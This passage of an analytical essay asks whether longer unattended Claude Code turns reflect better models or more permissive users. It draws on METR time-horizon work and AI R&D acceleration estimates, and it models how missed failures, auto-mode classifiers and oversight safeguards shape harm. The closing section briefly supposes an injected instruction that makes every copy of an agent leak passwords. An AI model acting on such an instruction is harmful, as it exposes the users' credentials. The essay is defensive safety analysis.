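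The estimate also depends on how long after a release it is measured. The ratio gives the short-run b after a few weeks and the larger long-run slope after several months. The long-run slope includes earned trust, so using it attributes more of a rise to capability. An analyst splitting a three-month rise should use slopes measured over about three months.

### What studies of demand for language models achieved

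The closest published work estimates how demand for language models responds to the price of tokens. This response differs from b in the autonomy model, because a developer can switch to a cheaper supplier and still give the agent the same freedom. But even the price response was hard to estimate, with much better data on prices than anyone has on burden.

Several companies host the same open-source model on OpenRouter at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues used these differences to estimate how price affects usage. Across models, a 1% higher price went with 0.55% fewer tokens, but this understates the effect of price because better models are both more expensive and more popular. When they held quality fixed by comparing hosts of the same model, the fall was about twice as large, at 1.08%. It was 1.11% when they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts.

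They call the result preliminary and acknowledge that they couldn't fully remove the influence of demand on prices. The 95% confidence interval around 1.11 runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so demand could respond more or less than proportionally to price. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests, partly by price, so some of the response may not come from users. The method can't cover closed models such as Claude, which cost nearly the same from every supplier. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open ones.

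Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, ran into the same lack of price changes. Across 53 models and 27 weeks, only about 0.02% of the variation in price came from changes to an individual model's price. The rest came from price differences between models, so the data could show very little about how a model's users respond to a new price.

Lisk addressed this by combining models into 20 broader products, such as one company's flagship models, which raised the share to about 23%. But the price of such a product can fall just because users move to a cheaper model within it. Averaging burden over all of a company's models would create the same problem, because the average would fall whenever users moved to a better model, even if no model had changed.

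Lisk used the number and quality of competing products, and the quality of the same company's other products, as instruments. They were strong, with F-statistics of 181 for price and 75 for a product's share within its group. But exclusion is doubtful, because a strong new rival can also draw users away directly, even if prices don't change. Lisk estimated that a 1% price rise reduced demand by 0.78%, but this depended on a guess that the whole market was twice the size of observed usage. The estimated reduction was 1.10% when the market was assumed to be 1.5 times observed usage. At three times, the model broke down and demand appeared to rise with price.

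Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, studied an agent directly but had no instrument. They followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and dated each one's adoption of Claude Code from the first commit that credited Claude as a co-author. In that month, the number of programming languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Most of the increase remained when they removed every commit credited to Claude, and they found no effect when they repeated the analysis with false adoption dates a year earlier.

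These checks could not rule out that a new project caused both changes. A developer might install Claude Code because she has decided to write an app in Rust, a language she doesn't know. Activity also rose slightly in the month before adoption, which fits this explanation. Quispe and Xu therefore call their results associations and list outside events that could settle the question: regional launches of a free tier, price changes, and eligibility cut-offs for institutional subscriptions.

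Such events would help show what adopting an agent does. They would be less useful for separating capability from permissiveness, because a free tier mainly brings in new users, and much of the question is why existing users delegate more. Answering that would take an event that changes the model or the permissions for existing users.

### Reporting a range

Without a valid instrument, an analyst can still narrow the range of possible answers. Imbens gives an example in which people choose to hunt or fish, whichever brings them the larger catch. Nobody observes what a fisherman would have caught by hunting, but it can't be more than he caught by fishing. Assumptions like this produce bounds, which may be wide.

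For agents, the analyst can set limits on how far exclusion fails and calculate ranges for a and b. In the earlier example, a release that came with publicity raised autonomy by 0.25 and lowered burden by 0.225. If the publicity raised permissiveness by between 0 and 0.07, then b is between (0.25 − 0.07) ÷ 0.225 = 0.8 and 0.25 ÷ 0.225 = 1.11. The new default raised autonomy by 0.24 and burden by 0.05. If its classifier lowered burden by between 0 and 0.07 at a given level of autonomy, then a is between 0.05 ÷ 0.24 = 0.21 and (0.05 + 0.07) ÷ 0.24 = 0.5.

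With these slopes, permissiveness accounts for 52% to 74% of the rise from 25 to 45 minutes if burden fell by 0.10, and 16% to 39% if it fell by 0.40. An analyst who doesn't know which figure for burden is right should report the full range, 16% to 74%, and not the midpoint, because there is no reason to think 45% is more likely than the other values. One range is entirely above 50% and the other entirely below, so a better measure of burden would show whether permissiveness caused most of the rise. In this case, an audit would be more useful than another natural experiment.

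These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them. A useful report would give the limits on each slope and the reason for choosing them, so that readers who expect more publicity or a better classifier can redo the calculation. It would also identify the users each slope comes from.

If the analyst can't defend any limits on the slopes, it is better not to publish a percentage. The sign test still works if the measure of burden comes from an audit. The analyst can also report how much autonomy changed after the release and after the new default. As Raymond and Dillon point out about contract reviews, the effect of an event is informative even if the event isn't a valid instrument.

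## How a wrong reading distorts safety forecasts

Forecasters can use the growth in exercised autonomy to predict how much agents will soon do unsupervised and how much harm they might cause, but these predictions depend on why autonomy rose. Users can become only so permissive, while developers can keep releasing better models. The two causes also have different effects on how many mistakes agents make.

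### Extrapolating the longest turns

Anthropic's longest Claude Code turns went from about 25 minutes to 45 in roughly 100 days. If that growth continued at a constant rate, they would double every

100 × ln 2 ÷ ln(45 ÷ 25) = 118 days

A year contains 3.1 such doublings, so the longest turns in January 2027 would last about 385 minutes, or 6.4 hours.

If permissiveness caused the rise, this forecast is much too high. Once users approve everything, more permission can't lengthen turns, and the agent still stops when it finishes or gets stuck. If the longest turns would reach 90 minutes with full approval, the rise from 25 to 45 minutes in the first 100 days closed 31% of the 65-minute gap. If another 31% of the remaining gap closes every 100 days, the longest turns will reach only 78 minutes a year later.

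The table compares several readings of the same rise. The middle rows use the two invented splits from the supply and demand model, in which capability caused 67% or 38% of the growth, measured in logarithms. These rows assume that capability keeps contributing at the same rate and that permissiveness stops rising.

| Reading of the rise | Longest turns a year later |
|---|---:|
| The whole trend continues | 6.4 hours |
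| Capability caused 67% and continues | 3.2 hours |
| Capability caused 38% and continues | 1.7 hours |
| Permissiveness caused it all; the model's limit is 3 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Permissiveness caused it all; the model's limit is 90 minutes | 1.3 hours |

The actual series fell below the 118-day doubling trend almost immediately. The trend implied a 99.9th percentile of about 58 minutes by 18 February 2026, when Anthropic published its study, but the study reports about 42. Fitting the growth rate to the 25-minute and 42-minute values instead lengthens the doubling time to 194 days and cuts the one-year forecast from 6.4 hours to 2.6. A forecast that changes this much with six more weeks of data isn't much use for planning.

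The trend may have resumed later. Extended to late April, it gives about 86 minutes, which is close to Jellyfish's 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. But Jellyfish measured different companies and included idle time, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Task difficulty and running time

Forecasters more often extrapolate METR's time horizon, which measures capability directly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, runs each AI agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the experts took. The 50% time horizon is the expert completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

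*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is close to the 118-day doubling time for the length of Claude Code's turns. However, the two figures describe different quantities over different periods, so their similarity does not confirm that better models were lengthening the turns.

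A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write code in one go. When Anthropic published its study, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, about seven times as long as the 42-minute turns. If an agent worked at four times human speed, it would finish a five-hour task in 75 minutes, less than twice as long as those turns.

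Even that comparison is rough. METR's experts know little about the project beforehand, so a developer working on her own code might need much less than five hours. Many users also need more than a 50% chance of success, including the developer who is willing to redo only one job in ten.

An agent's odds of success also vary among tasks near its horizon. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns to recognise the tasks on which the agent always succeeds can safely delegate work that would be risky for someone else to delegate. The usable share of a deployment overhang therefore depends partly on users' skill.

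Equal growth in task length doesn't always require equal growth in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If users move from 5-minute tasks to 20-minute ones, the model may have needed little improvement to handle them.

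The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than its level. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A five-hour horizon could be anything from 2.2 to 11.5 hours. An analyst can sensibly compare how fast capability and exercised autonomy are growing, but the data are too imprecise to calculate the size of the overhang by subtracting exercised autonomy from capability.

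Scores on the tasks METR can grade automatically may also overstate what the models can do. METR's update included some tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations based on METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam concludes that the influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Messy work probably explains a lot of these large gaps, but workplace results also depend on which jobs people hand over and how well they explain them. If staff give a better model harder jobs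 of the same length, its measured success rate can stay flat even though the model has improved.

### Evidence on capability from outside the logs

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of other evidence on capability. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), over eleven weeks METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

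The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. User trust doesn't affect benchmark scores, so AECI is much cleaner evidence of capability growth than longer turns.

The estimate still has weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks. Outsiders also can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

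METR also had to separate AI's contribution to the acceleration from the possible effects of more computing power or more staff. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

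The assessment also covered models that customers had never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that capability jumped once and then returned to its old rate of progress. The data on internal models make that argument hard to defend. Customer logs can't show whether unreleased models are improving faster, however well an analyst separates capability from permissiveness.

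Errors in an estimate like METR's grow as forecasters build on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working. Capability depends on both computing power and better software, so if only software has sped up, software progress must be perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on experiments, which need computing power. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. If AI had made software progress only 1.5 times as fast and something else explained the rest, the same calculation would give 2.25 times.

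Cotra's final estimate is about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find. Forecasters took the assessment seriously, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many of them reconsidering when to expect very powerful AI.

### Attribution in company risk reports

Whether a company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds can depend on why progress sped up. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To cross it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. A doubling that came entirely from more computing power wouldn't count.

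Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

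METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had probably already met it.

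Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that report too, and thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. This is also a reason to be cautious about the informal estimates of Anthropic's staff, who told the company that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra notes that this is close to her own figure of ten. But people's sense of being faster may reflect how much they delegate as well as what the model can do.

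### From unattended actions to harm

A simple formula shows why the cause of a rise affects the harm to expect:

expected harm = unattended actions × failure rate × share of failures missed

An unattended action is one that nobody checks before it happens. A missed failure is one that nobody catches in time to prevent the damage. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Before | Better model | More permissive users |
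|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unattended actions | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Share of failures missed | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Missed failures | 10 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Harm compared with before | 1 | 1.08 | 2.16 |

Agents take 1.8 times as many unattended actions whether the model has improved or users have become more permissive. If the model has improved, its failure rate falls to 0.6 times its earlier level, so harm rises by 8%. If users have become more permissive, the failure rate stays the same and people miss more of the failures, so harm more than doubles.

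Harm can rise even when the model improves. With 1.8 times as many actions, the failure rate must fall to 0.56 times its old value to offset the increase. If users also become less careful as they come to trust the new model, and miss 60% of its failures, harm rises by 30% instead of 8%.

The formula also weights every failure equally. In Anthropic's sample of API tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose a better model leads people to delegate more consequential work, and the irreversible share doubles to 1.6%. If those actions fail as often as any others, harm from irreversible failures rises by a factor of 2 × 1.08 = 2.16, the same as total harm in the permissive case. So even an analyst who correctly attributes the change in usage to a better model still needs to check what people are using it for.

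### Trust mistaken for capability

Suppose users have become more permissive, but an analyst concludes that the model has improved. The analyst then forecasts 10.8 missed failures, when the actual number is 21.6.

The logs may even seem to support the wrong reading, because they omit the failures that users miss. In this example, users catch 8 failures per 1,000 actions instead of 10, so the recorded failure rate falls by 20% even though the model hasn't changed. A company that relied on this figure might loosen its permission settings further, and users would then miss even more failures.

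The error also compounds. If the same changes happen three times in a row, the analyst who attributes them to the model expects harm to rise by 26%, but it rises about tenfold. The changes can't happen a fourth time, because users would have to miss 104% of failures, but a great deal of harm can occur before users reach that limit.

Meanwhile, the forecast of model progress is too high. A developer who expects six-hour turns next year may spend heavily preparing for models that don't arrive, when the immediate problem is that fewer people are checking the current model's work.

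### Capability mistaken for trust

The opposite mistake makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose an analyst attributes longer turns to users' growing confidence and expects turn length to level off once most users approve everything. If the model is improving, turns will keep getting longer, and the company may be late to test whether its models can do dangerous things, such as carry out a cyberattack without help. More careful users wouldn't solve that problem, because someone who wants to misuse an agent has no reason to supervise it more closely.

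Flat usage is just as easy to misread. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made on 14 January 2026. She had expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was very wide (5.3 to 66 hours), but Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative. By November, the horizon had reached about a working week.

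Between mid-January and Opus 4.6's release on 5 February, Claude Code's longest turns became shorter. Someone watching only the logs might have concluded that progress was stalling, shortly before a new model seemed to more than double the time horizon. Cotra followed capability measurements closely and still guessed too low, so a forecaster with only usage logs would probably have done worse.

### When an overhang closes suddenly

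A deployment overhang can make the present look safer than the near future, because a single product decision can put much of the unused autonomy into use at once.

Suppose an agent takes 10 unattended actions per session in Manual mode and 40 in auto mode, and 20% of sessions use auto mode. The average is 16. If a new default raises that share to 80%, the average jumps to 34, a 2.1-fold increase with no change in the model. At a doubling time of 118 days, that much growth would take about four months. After the jump, moving the remaining sessions to auto mode could raise the average by only another 18%, so extrapolating from the jump would be as misleading as failing to allow for it beforehand.

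A forecast should give separate figures for each plausible default. If the default is as likely to change as not, the average forecast is 25 unattended actions per session, but neither outcome matches that average. A safety team needs to be ready for the higher figure, which is 34 unattended actions per session.

Harm doesn't have to increase when agents take more unattended actions. If people currently miss half of the failures, harm stays level as long as they and the new automatic checks together miss no more than 24%. Claude Code's auto mode may well have met such a threshold for dangerous commands, since it blocked far more of them than human testers refused. However, a flaw in a shared classifier affects everyone who relies on it at the same time, whereas different users overlook different things.

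Even if a model can do more on its own than users currently allow, letting it do so isn't necessarily safe. It might be able to finish a three-hour job and still fail in ways that nobody would notice until later. Before changing a default, a company can give the new setting to a small random group of users and audit the results to measure how far autonomy rises and how many more failures get through.

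### Matching safeguards to causes

The table lists the safeguards that most directly address each diagnosis. These are priorities, because several causes usually operate at once and a company would normally need more than one safeguard.

| Likely cause of the rise | What a forecast should assume | What to strengthen first |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Growth can continue with each new model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, security, and automatic monitoring that can follow long tasks |
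| More permissive users | Growth slows as users approach full approval | Random audits, clearer displays of what the agent is doing, and easy ways to stop it or undo its work |
| A new default | One jump, then little more from the same change | Gradual rollout, testing of automatic checks, and a quick way to restore the old setting |
| New users or kinds of work | Growth depends on who joins and what they delegate | Limits and expert review suited to the new work |
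| More skilled users | Growth slows as users finish learning | Guidance for beginners, and audits to confirm that results have improved |

Anthropic's autonomy study makes recommendations that fit several of these rows. It recommends that developers monitor models after release and train them to recognise their own uncertainty, and that product designers give users a clear view of the agent's work and simple ways to redirect it. It opposes rules that would make people approve every action. Anthropic has an interest in avoiding such rules, but its testers' low catch rate suggests that more approval prompts would do little to correct growing permissiveness.

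New kinds of work deserve particular attention because most of the evidence comes from programming. Software is unusually easy to check because a developer can run it to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and expects this to slow the growth of trust in those fields. But people with deadlines might delegate anyway and check less.

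### The case for counting exposure alone

Someone responsible for preventing accidents could object that this attribution is unnecessary. If agents take 1.8 times as many unattended actions, there are 1.8 times as many opportunities for something to go wrong, whatever the reason. Companies can count actions directly, whereas estimates of the split between capability and permissiveness may range from 16% to 74%. Waiting for a better estimate could also become an excuse for doing nothing.

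This argument is strong for some decisions. A company deciding how many staff it needs to respond to incidents should plan for the total volume of agent activity. Total volume also matters for very rare disasters, where nobody has seen enough failures to know the rate. If an attacker finds an instruction that makes every copy of an agent leak passwords, the damage depends largely on how many agents are running and what they can access.

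Exposure alone is not enough to forecast harm from ordinary failures. It is the same in both invented cases, but one case causes twice as much harm as the other. A safety team that looked only at exposure also couldn't tell whether growth was about to level off or a better model would keep it going. The team might choose the wrong remedy, such as asking users to be more careful when the new model has made much more dangerous tasks possible.

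Some safeguards work whether capability or trust is the cause. One is to require a person's approval for irreversible actions and let the agent carry out the rest. On Anthropic's figures, that would mean about 8 requests per 1,000 actions, perhaps few enough for people to read each one properly. But irreversible actions are hard to recognise beforehand. Even in hindsight, Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. Recognising them is easier for a developer who controls the agent's tools, because she knows which tools can send a payment or delete a database.
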